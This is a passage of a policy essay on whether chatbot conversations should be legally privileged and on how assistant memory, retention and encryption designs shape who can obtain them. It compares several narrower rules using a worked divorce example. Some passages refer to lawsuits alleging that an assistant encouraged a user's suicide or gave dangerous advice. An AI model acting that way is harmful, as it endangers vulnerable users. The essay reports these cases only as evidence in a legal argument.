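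OpenAI has also weakened its own case for a privilege. A ChatGPT user sued the company for allegedly disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI replied that she had accepted policies saying users' prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). That defense is hard to reconcile with Altman's comparison to a doctor.

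### A relationship worth encouraging?

Wigmore's third condition, that the relationship be one society wants to foster, favours a privilege for people who use an assistant for legal help. Roth and Wexler report that San Francisco's public defenders were so overburdened that they risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases. Many other people have no lawyer. Society has good reason to let them use an assistant to prepare a case without showing their strategy to the other side.

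Companionship is harder to defend under this condition because lawmakers are trying to limit it, at least for children. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March. According to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*, the bill has cleared a Senate committee and would stop chatbots from using long-term memories of past conversations with minors. It would also require chatbots to remind minors repeatedly that they aren't talking to a human. If Congress passed the bill, it could hardly claim to want to encourage children's relationships with chatbots.

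Robbins also warns that companies might use a privilege to market their products as confidential therapists, which could draw people away from human care.

### Evidence of crime

A privilege would do the most damage when the chats are the best evidence. Roth and Wexler mention a suspect in Florida killings who asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime. The usual exception for crime and fraud would probably keep those prompts available as evidence, because the suspect wanted help hiding a crime.

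The exception might not cover Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student who damaged several cars and then asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. A client can ask a lawyer the same question in confidence, so a general privilege for AI might have kept one of the clearest signs of his guilt out of court.

In *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court reasoned that courts lose little evidence to a privilege because, without one, people wouldn't say much of what it protects. That argument doesn't work for chatbots while people keep confessing to them without any protection.

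Critics also fear that people would hide incriminating documents by pasting them into an assistant. Courts already hold that a contract doesn't become privileged when a client sends it to a lawyer, and the same rule could apply to a contract uploaded to ChatGPT.

### Evidence against the company

Robbins objects that an AI privilege would "entrench corporate opacity". When an assistant gives dangerous advice, the conversation may be the only good evidence of what it said. Regulators might also need conversations to find out whether a product is safe.

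A partial answer is to give the privilege to users and let them waive it. That would help a user, or a dead user's family, who wanted to sue OpenAI, but not someone whom a user had harmed. The estate of Suzanne Adams, for example, wants the chats of the son who killed her, so it would need someone else's waiver. Any privilege would therefore need an exception for claims about how the product behaved. A judge could protect the user by reading the conversations first and removing unrelated passages.

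### A listener without duties

Robbins argues that the law protects relationships rather than functions, and that nobody wants a privilege for calculators because they can do some of an accountant's work. An assistant has no licence to lose, and no court can punish it for disclosing a secret.

The company that runs the assistant can be punished, however. A legislature could impose a duty of confidentiality on the company and let users sue if it broke that duty. Spouses have a privilege without any licence or professional code, so the lack of a licence can't be a sufficient objection, although marriage does involve mutual obligations that a subscription lacks.

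### Confiding or searching?

Gilman would leave ordinary searches unprotected. His example is Jonathan Rinderknecht, the defendant in the Palisades fire case. Gilman considers Rinderknecht's question about cigarettes and fault equivalent to an internet search, but he would protect a message in which Rinderknecht said how "amazing" it had felt to burn a Bible.

As these examples show, the line is hard to draw. Someone asking about blame may be seeking advice at least as seriously as someone describing how they felt about burning a book. One conversation can contain both kinds of message, and a memory system might combine them in a single note.

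In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, the privacy scholar Peter Swire says he can imagine a privilege in "limited circumstances", after a "clear announcement" that the chatbot is acting as a lawyer or doctor. That rule would be easier for a court to apply, but it wouldn't protect someone who starts talking about a recipe and ends up describing their depression. Robbins adds that people could abuse labels such as "therapy mode" by applying them to unrelated conversations.

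Robbins also thinks sorting billions of conversations by purpose is unworkable. This overstates the problem, because a court would need to sort only the conversations that someone demanded in a case. Still, a single user's history could take a judge days to read.

### Who could waive it?

The International Center for Law & Economics assumes that the user would hold the privilege, but asks whether the provider should be able, or even required, to claim it for them. The provider should be required to, because it may receive a subpoena before the user knows about it. A lawyer has a similar duty to protect a client's privilege.

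The provider shouldn't be able to waive the privilege. If it could, OpenAI might release conversations that helped its defence and cite users' privacy to withhold those that hurt it.

Deciding who can waive the privilege is harder after the user dies. If the privilege survived the user's death and nobody could waive it, a family couldn't use the chats to show that an assistant had encouraged the user's suicide. If any executor or administrator could waive it, the user's secrets might go to the person the user most wanted to keep them from. For example, when someone dies without a will, many states give the surviving spouse the first claim to administer the estate, and separated couples are usually still married.

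Khadka and colleagues suggest limiting access after death by purpose, and the same limits could apply to waiver. The user could also name someone else to decide whether to waive the privilege.

### Six narrower rules

Lawmakers and courts could choose one of these rules instead, or combine several:

- Treat assistant memory as an ordinary document. An opponent could get it from whoever holds it if it was relevant and the request was proportionate. Police would need only whatever the Constitution required, and work-product protection would still apply.
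- Protect it like email. The provider could give the text to police only with a warrant, and could not give it to a civil litigant without the user's consent. The user would still have to hand over relevant conversations.
- Create a qualified privilege. The user could refuse until the other side proved that it needed the material and couldn't reasonably get the information elsewhere. A judge would then read the material privately and release only what was necessary.
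- Protect only health and legal conversations. The privilege would apply if the user was seeking that kind of help, and everything else would follow the ordinary rules.
- Bar the use of inferred profiles. Nobody could obtain or use conclusions that the system drew and the user never stated. The user's own words would remain available.
- Give the provider duties of loyalty. It would have to use the record in the user's interest, and could not sell it or volunteer it to an opponent. It would still have to obey a valid court order.

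The qualified privilege has a useful precedent in Canada, where judges apply Wigmore's conditions case by case. In *M. (A.) v. Ryan* (1997), a woman sued a psychiatrist for sexual abuse, and he demanded another psychiatrist's records of her treatment. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that let his lawyers and expert witnesses see some of the records but barred him from seeing them.

Robbins opposes a privilege but supports something fairly close to a limited one for mental health and crisis conversations. He would have legislatures limit what providers keep and how they use it, and allow disclosure only under a judge's supervision. He therefore disagrees less with advocates of a limited privilege than the title of his essay suggests.

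Some current bills focus on the provider. eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon to protect health and location data that people give to AI services. According to EPIC, a New Jersey bill would add privacy safeguards for chatbots and let people sue if a chatbot harmed them. A ban on sales could keep a conversation away from data brokers, but wouldn't by itself stop a spouse from demanding the conversation in court.

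### One note in four disputes

Suppose an assistant has saved this note about a woman who has left her husband: "drinking again since the separation; has an account the spouse does not know of". She mentioned the account while asking for help with a budget, but she never said she was drinking. The assistant inferred that from her questions about hangovers.

The note could matter in four situations:

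- A cyclist sues her after a collision and claims she was drunk.
- She and her husband disagree in their divorce about property and where their children should live.
- She dies before the divorce is final, without a will, and her husband becomes the administrator of her estate.
- Police investigate the collision as a possible case of drunk driving.

The secret account has nothing to do with the collision, so a judge should keep it out of the cyclist's lawsuit under any of the rules. A properly limited police warrant shouldn't cover it either. The table shows what would happen to the rest, assuming present law applies wherever a rule doesn't.

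| Rule | Lawsuit | Divorce | Death | Police | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General privilege | Hides the drinking | Hides both, unless there is an exception for children's safety | Hides both until the administrator waives it | Keeps the drinking out of evidence | The woman, especially if she is willing to lie |
| Ordinary document | Reveals the drinking | Reveals both | Reveals both to the husband | Reveals the drinking | Her opponents |
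| Email-style protection | Reveals the drinking, through her | Reveals both, through her | Hides both, unless she had consented or a court orders release | Reveals the drinking, with a warrant | Users who die or whom police investigate |
| Qualified privilege | Reveals the drinking if the cyclist lacks other good evidence | Reveals only what the husband needs and can't get elsewhere | Reveals the account if the estate needs it | Reveals the drinking if police lack other good evidence | People on either side with a strong reason |
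| Health and legal conversations only | Probably hides the drinking | Probably hides the drinking but reveals the account | Probably hides the drinking until the administrator waives it | Probably hides the drinking | Users who ask for recognised kinds of help |
| Bar on inferred profiles | Hides the note about drinking, but not her questions | Hides the note about drinking, but reveals the account | Hides the note about drinking; present law decides the rest | Hides the note about drinking, but not her questions | Users about whom the system guessed wrong |
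| Duties of loyalty | Reveals the drinking | Reveals both | Follows present law | Reveals the drinking, after a valid demand | Users whose data advertisers or brokers want |

Under a general privilege, the cyclist's lawyer could still ask her under oath whether she had been drinking, and she would still have to declare a bank account in the divorce. The privilege would keep strangers from reading her messages, and her opponents would lose little unless she lied, in which case they would lose the record that might have exposed her.

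Email-style protection would make almost no difference to the divorce, because her husband could demand the conversations from her. It would help much more after her death, when the only complete copy might be on the provider's servers.

With a qualified privilege, the judge could rule on the two halves of the note separately. The judge might first order her to complete her financial statement, and release the note's reference to the account only if she omitted the account from the statement. On the children's safety, an alcohol test would be better evidence than an inference from questions about hangovers. But someone would have to pay lawyers to argue over what to release. She also couldn't know in advance what would stay private, which is why the Supreme Court refused to balance interests case by case for therapy.

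A privilege for health and legal conversations would also cover only part of the note, because the questions about hangovers arguably sought medical advice and the question about a budget did not. If she had told a companion app that she was drinking, without asking for help, neither part would be protected, so her privacy would depend on how she had phrased the conversation.

The bar on inferred profiles would be hard to apply to this note, because it doesn't show which half she stated herself. Someone would have to compare the note with the conversation log. If the log no longer existed, a court should treat the note as an inference.

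If she died, her husband could waive a general privilege as administrator of her estate and read the note she had wanted to keep from him. He would need to know about the account to settle the estate if it was at a bank, but not if it was on a dating site. A judge or neutral reviewer could check which it was and, if it was at a bank, give him only the bank's name.

Duties of loyalty would do little for her once the provider received a valid demand, but they could help her much earlier by making the provider consider whether recording a guess about her drinking served her interests.

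## How would access rules change what an assistant should remember?

The easier it is for others to obtain a record, the stronger the case for not keeping it. Courts and legislatures decide who may demand an assistant's memory, but providers decide how much of it exists, where it is stored and who can read it. Google's handling of location data shows how a design change can affect a legal demand.

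### How Google stopped answering geofence warrants

By 2020 Google was receiving more than 11,000 geofence warrants a year, over ten times as many as in 2018. It could answer them because it kept everyone's Location History in one central store. In its brief in *Chatrie*, Google (2026) reports that it has objected to more than 3,000 such warrants since 2022, usually by letter. In over 2,500 of those cases, the police never replied. One warrant it defeated in court covered more than 1,000 people who had attended funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico.

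In December 2023 Google announced that it would start saving this history on users' own devices. According to Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*, the company would also delete data after three months by default, instead of 18, for people who newly turned the feature on. Users could keep a cloud backup, encrypted so that Google could not read it. By July 2025 Google had deleted or moved all the old records on its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History.

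The warrants probably contributed to this change, but this has not been proven. In its announcement, Google gave user control as the reason and did not mention the police. The best evidence of a link is an employee's statement to Forbes, repeated in SiliconANGLE's *Google Maps receives privacy upgrades reportedly designed to end geofence warrants* (2023), that the update was "explicitly" designed to end geofence warrants.

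Google was under other pressure over location data. *Google settles charges of user location-tracking for $391.5 million* (Collins, 2022) reports that the company agreed in November 2022 to pay 40 states to settle an investigation into how it tracked users. Earlier that year, after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, Google had promised to delete records of visits to places such as abortion clinics. EPIC says that researchers and reporters repeatedly found it had not kept the promise. A Bloomberg Businessweek investigation into police use of location data appeared three months before the announcement, according to TechCentral, though that is little time to plan such a large change.

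Google also acted before the Supreme Court had decided whether these demands were searches, so the episode doesn't show how a company behaves once the access rules are settled. Still, the episode shows that a company can end a whole class of demands by giving up its ability to read the data. The protection is limited because Google still collects other location data and police can still get warrants for individual users' records, as EFF (2023) pointed out. The change also made Timeline less convenient, because users can no longer open this map of their past movements on a computer (Google).

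An assistant is harder to redesign in this way. A phone can map its owner's movements by itself, but the most capable language models run on the provider's servers and need the text of a message to answer it.

### Whom each design stops

Providers already use several designs that limit who can read a conversation later. Each stops some people and leaves others almost unaffected.

| Design | Current example | Whom it can stop | Who may still get the record |
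|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention | Gemini's default deletion after 18 months (autumn 2025) | Anyone who asks after the deadline | Anyone who asks sooner, or who gets an order to preserve it |
| Temporary chats | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Someone scrolling through the account; anyone who asks after the provider deletes its copy | Police or a litigant who acts before then |
| Storage on the user's device | ChatGPT's desktop app | Those who ask the provider, including police with a reverse warrant | Anyone who can unlock or search the device; an opponent in discovery |
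| Encryption the provider can't undo | Proton's Lumo, for saved chats | Those who ask the provider for saved text | An opponent in discovery; anyone using the unlocked account |
| Confidential computing | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The provider's staff, and those who would order them to read a message during processing | Anyone with access to copies on the user's device |
| Keeping a conclusion without the conversation | OpenAI's safety summaries, in part | People who need the user's exact words | People for whom the conclusion is enough |
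| Asking before keeping sensitive facts | Claude's setting for sensitive topics | People who obtain only the saved memories | Anyone who obtains the conversation log |

OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that a temporary chat can still draw on existing memories unless the user chooses otherwise before typing anything. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one. If the chat sends data to an outside service, that company may keep the data for longer than OpenAI's 30 days. Claude users can also switch memory off for a single chat (Anthropic), but this doesn't change how long Anthropic keeps the text.

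Storing chats on the user's device moves the risk from the provider to the user. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its desktop app keeps conversations on the user's computer by default, although files uploaded through the Mac app go to the cloud. This would keep a civil subpoena to OpenAI from producing old chats. But police and opposing parties have often found chats by searching the user's own device, and local storage doesn't prevent this. It also leaves the family unable to read the chats if the user dies and nobody knows the password.

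A local record can grow quickly. Since August 2026, a ChatGPT plugin has let Mac users search years of their text messages. Sataua reports that the texts stay on the computer by default, but if the user stores the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, texts quoted in it are stored there too and may feed into saved memories. The friends who wrote them are not notified. Paul Walsh, a security expert, calls this a potential "side door" around encrypted messaging, because the authorities could ask OpenAI for messages that Apple can't read.

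Encryption works well for messages between two people because only their devices hold the keys. With a chatbot, the provider is often at one end of the conversation, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out. A provider can partly solve this by encrypting the history after it answers. Proton's assistant Lumo does this with keys that Proton doesn't hold, though its servers have to read each message first.

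Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was "very serious" about encryption but had no timeline. *Encrypted ChatGPT?* (Servan-Schreiber, 2025) links those remarks to the court order about deleted chats. If so, this is another case of a legal demand prompting talk of redesign. The post says the order forced OpenAI to hand the chats over, but at that point OpenAI only had to keep them. While resisting the newspapers' demand for 20 million conversations, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encryption on the user's device that would make chats inaccessible even to the company. It also planned automated checks for safety problems. If those checks can pass a conversation to human reviewers, a court could try to order OpenAI to retrieve conversations the same way. ChatGPT's "locked chats" don't personalise a user's other chats (OpenAI), but that limit doesn't by itself stop the company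 from reading them.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the message while the server works on it. A special processor runs the model in a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator can't inspect. Before sending anything, the user's device gets a signed fingerprint of the software running on the processor and compares it with a published version. If they match, the device encrypts the message so that only the sealed area can open it, then sends it. Apple does this for requests too demanding for an iPhone, and deletes the data after answering.

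The user still has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from such processors. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, but they needed physical access to the server. Police might get that access by serving a warrant on the provider. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a curious employee than against a determined government.

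### Keeping less than the conversation

A provider could also keep a short conclusion and discard the words behind it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a similar approach in May, called safety summaries. These are brief notes about signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only in serious situations, but it also keeps the conversations under its usual rules.

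A short note exposes less of a person's life than the full log, but it may be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That is good enough to make a chatbot more careful, but a prosecutor might treat a note about possible violence as far more certain than it is. A provider that keeps only conclusions should at least record whether the user stated each one or the system inferred it.

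Claude asks before saving facts about sensitive topics such as health or religion. The first time it declines to save one, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on memory for these topics. Once the setting is on, the user sees a notice each time Claude saves such a fact, and turning it off deletes those already saved (Anthropic). This is a sensible way to ask, because the user has a real example to consider. But The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objects that Claude now saves other facts during a conversation, which removes the pause at the end when the user might have decided that none of it was worth keeping.

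### What people want an assistant to forget

The study *What should AI forget?* offers some evidence about where users would draw the line. From the 179 occasions that 146 Americans described, Xu and colleagues derived 15 categories of information that people wanted forgotten:

- **Identity and beliefs:** identifying details, cultural and ethnic background, and ideological beliefs
- **Practical affairs:** health, money, legal proceedings, and career-sensitive information
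- **Relationships:** romantic relationships, family, and risky relationships with other people
- **Inner life and experience:** sexual and bodily matters, emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, traumatic events, and stigmatised activities

Privacy laws commonly protect information about health and religion, but not a confession of loneliness or self-disgust. What counts as sensitive also depends on context. Someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

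The list does not show how common each wish is, because the researchers recruited only people who had already wanted something forgotten. But it overlaps heavily with what family courts examine, such as money, health, relationships and children.

The researchers then built a prototype called FENCE. The user chooses categories once, and a small model on the user's computer checks each message against them. If a message matches, FENCE keeps the conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. The user can change that period or keep the conversation.

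Fifteen people each tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page with the same invented scenario, based on something they had once regretted sharing. Twelve found FENCE's behaviour easier to understand, and FENCE was rated higher for usability and trust. On the ordinary version, only three found the memory controls without help, while seven simply asked the assistant to forget. These are first impressions from a small group, but they suggest that a delete button in a settings menu protects few people.

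Automatic sorting misses some sensitive information and applies some labels wrongly. On 1,300 test messages, the small model that FENCE uses caught 82% of the sensitive labels the researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it applied were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 94%, with similar precision, but using it would mean sending every message to Google to determine what the assistant should forget.

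FENCE wouldn't stop most legal demands. Xu and colleagues don't address access by the provider, and their prototype sent messages to Google's Gemini to generate replies. FENCE could also delete conversations that a user has a legal duty to preserve. All 15 categories, including legal proceedings, are on by default, so a user who asked about a lawsuit might lose the conversation a day later. A commercial version should suspend deletion when a user mentions a likely lawsuit, and explain why.

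### A simple test for keeping an item

An assistant, or its user, could decide what to keep by comparing the expected benefit with the expected harm:

keep the item if *B* > *p* × *H*

Here *B* is what the item is worth to the user over a given period, *p* is the chance that someone obtains it against the user's wishes in that time, and *H* is the harm if they do.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a legal demand exposes a particular item. The chance over ten years is:

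1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If the provider deletes the item after 90 days, the chance is only:

1 − 0.98^(90/365) ≈ 0.5%

The time limit doesn't make a demand less likely. Someone who uses the assistant for ten years still has an 18% chance of facing one, but the demand would reach only the latest 90 days of conversation.

Suppose a saved note about the tenant's insomnia spares them a dollar's worth of explaining each month, or $120 over ten years. If the landlord's lawyer got hold of it, the tenant would lose $2,000 in compensation. At an 18% chance of that happening, the expected harm is $360, which is more than the $120 benefit, so the assistant shouldn't keep the note. A note about a peanut allergy might be just as useful but cause only $50 of harm if the lawyer got it. Its expected harm would be $9, so the assistant should keep it.

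Deleting the insomnia note after 90 days wouldn't justify saving it, because its benefit would fall to about $3 and its expected harm only to $10. A time limit helps when an item is useful only briefly. Remembering a conversation about a secret job application might be worth $20 to the user in the first 90 days and $5 over the rest of the decade, with a harm of $1,000 if the user's employer found out. The expected harm is $5 in the first 90 days and nearly $180 afterwards, so the assistant should keep the conversation for 90 days and then delete it.

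If a new law cut the yearly chance of exposure from 2% to 0.5%, the ten-year chance would fall to about 5%. The expected harm from the insomnia note would then be $100, and the note would be worth keeping. But a law that only restricted what the provider could disclose wouldn't help this tenant, because the landlord could still demand the note from the tenant directly.

Real risks vary much more. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and gets very few government requests for their conversations, so 2% is far too high for that kind of demand, but it is probably too low for someone in a bitter divorce. The chance of a demand and the harm it would do tend to rise together, often after the user has already written the damaging message.

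Memory may help less than providers suggest. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, assistants completed nearly every task without it. Those tasks were fairly self-contained, and memory would matter more in a project that lasted months. Still, the provider shouldn't be the only one to judge the benefit, because it gains from keeping data that improves its product while the user suffers most of the harm.

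### When a record helps

The test should also account for the ways disclosure can help the user. In 2009, Brooklyn prosecutors dropped a robbery charge against Rodney Bradford after confirming that an update had been posted to his Facebook page from his father's home in Manhattan around the time of the crime. A conversation log could give someone a similar alibi, or show that a parent accused of neglect had spent months asking how to help a sick child.

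Memory can also help in a crisis. OpenAI tested its safety summaries on simulated conversations where the danger became clear only across several chats. The summaries raised ChatGPT's score for safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases of harm to others (OpenAI). The company designed these tests to be difficult, so the gains in everyday use may differ. The results are still a good reason for an assistant to remember something about a user who has talked of suicide.

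This benefit somewhat reduces users' control, because ChatGPT can use such safety information even when they have turned memory off. OpenAI says this on its help pages, but it should also say it beside the memory switch, because someone who turns memory off may reasonably think that nothing carries over.

A record may also be the only evidence of what the assistant did wrong. If ChatGPT had deleted Adam Raine's conversations after a day, his parents would have found it much harder to sue OpenAI. A provider that suddenly starts deleting records very quickly may therefore be protecting itself as well as its users.

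One solution is to give users a lasting copy of their conversations, encrypted so that the provider can't read it. The user could name someone to receive the key after their death. The provider would keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text, so that a court could check whether the copy was genuine. An opponent could still ask a judge to make the user open the file. But an innocent suspect or a bereaved family would have the conversations as evidence, and the company would have no readable archive to hand over when served with a demand.

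### Does fear of being read change what people say?

If people hide things from an assistant because they fear a court, that loss should also count in deciding what the assistant remembers. The best-known evidence of such a chilling effect is Jonathon Penney's study of Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations. It followed 48 articles and found that their views dropped suddenly in June 2013, then declined over a longer period.

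Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries over the same period. People searched less for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms, which are closer to what people tell an assistant. Both studies measured reactions to a huge news story about spying, which drew far more attention than a divorce lawyer's request for documents does. Neither study can show whether people found the information some other way.

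Research suggests that people are more guarded with a chatbot or virtual interviewer when they think another person may see what they say. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people answered personal questions from a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a human did. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that some people who share a chatbot account delete sensitive questions or avoid asking them because the other person may look at the history.

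Users can picture a flatmate reading their chats much more easily than they can picture a judge or a police officer doing so. In a 2024 study, Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that many misunderstood the privacy risks, and that the software's human-like manner encouraged them to reveal more. Participants in the FENCE study described sharing things "in the heat of the moment" or while half awake. One said that automatic protection felt "much safer", though the study did not measure whether it led anyone to disclose more.

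EFF warns, without offering data, that people might stop asking chatbots sensitive questions. This is plausible for people with an obvious reason to fear that officials will read their chats, such as those without legal immigration status. For most others, the problem now is probably that they speak freely because they don't know who may read the conversation later.

### What an assistant should tell its user

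An assistant should tell people about the risk, even though doing so may make some of them less candid. Therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, and an assistant can do the same in two or three sentences: "We keep this conversation until you delete it, and for up to 30 days afterwards. A court can order you to hand it over. Police can get it from us with a warrant."

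The warning's wording has to match the user's country and the company's actual practice. It should appear when the user first turns memory on, not only in a privacy policy. In *Chatrie*, the lack of such a warning in Google's prompt counted against the government.

A general warning is easy to forget, so the assistant should repeat it when it matters. If a tenant asks for help with suing a landlord, the assistant could mention that the other side may ask for the conversation, that a lawyer can offer stronger confidentiality, and that the tenant should stop deleting relevant chats. If a user says they want to die, the assistant should help them first, because a legal warning at that moment could lead them to end the conversation.

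Assistants also need to be precise about what they delete when a user asks them to forget something. In the FENCE study, one participant using the ordinary version asked the assistant to forget a phone number. It agreed, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." To answer honestly, the assistant would need to distinguish between the saved memory, the conversation and the provider's temporary copies, and explain how to delete each one.

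A language model may describe its own memory incorrectly, so Xu and colleagues want the surrounding software to keep a record that users can inspect, showing what it withheld from memory and under which category. The record would make the protection easier to check, but an opponent who obtained it could learn that the user had discussed "stigmatized or taboo activities" on a particular night. The software should show the user the record and then delete it quickly, unless the user asks to keep it.

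Some information has to come from the company. EFF asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court, notify users before complying with a legal demand, and regularly publish how many demands they receive, with bulk demands counted separately. The separate count would be especially useful because a single request to identify everyone who typed a phrase could affect more people than a hundred ordinary warrants.

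### Should an assistant refuse to remember some things?

Claude refuses to save criminal history, immigration status, government identity numbers and financial account numbers, even if the user asks, and it tells the user when it declines (Anthropic). An assistant clearly shouldn't keep identity numbers, because a user can retype one in seconds and a thief could do great damage with it. Immigration status is a harder case, because someone preparing a visa application might want the assistant to remember it for months, but disclosure could lead to their deportation.

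Refusing to save information protects users from changes in the law that they can't foresee. A woman who told an assistant about a legal abortion in 2021 could not have known how her state would treat abortion two years later. If the assistant had saved what she said, the record would still exist after the rules she relied on had changed.

Remembering too little also does harm. An assistant that forgets a user's epilepsy might later suggest something dangerous, so users should normally be able to ask it to remember a diagnosis. The case for not remembering is stronger when the assistant has inferred something sensitive that the user never said. A guess that someone drinks too much or is planning to leave their spouse may be wrong, and they may never get the chance to see and correct it. An assistant should use such a guess only in the conversation that prompted it, except that it may keep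 short-lived notes about a serious danger to someone's life.

The same caution should apply to other people's secrets. The tenant can decide to have an assistant remember their own insomnia, but their sister had no say in whether it remembered her illness. The assistant can use that detail to help the tenant write her a kind letter, then leave it out of the saved memory.

Refusing to remember a fact does little if the same fact stays in the conversation log for years. A provider that considers a fact too dangerous to remember should also offer to delete the message that contains it, once the user no longer needs the message and has no duty to preserve it.
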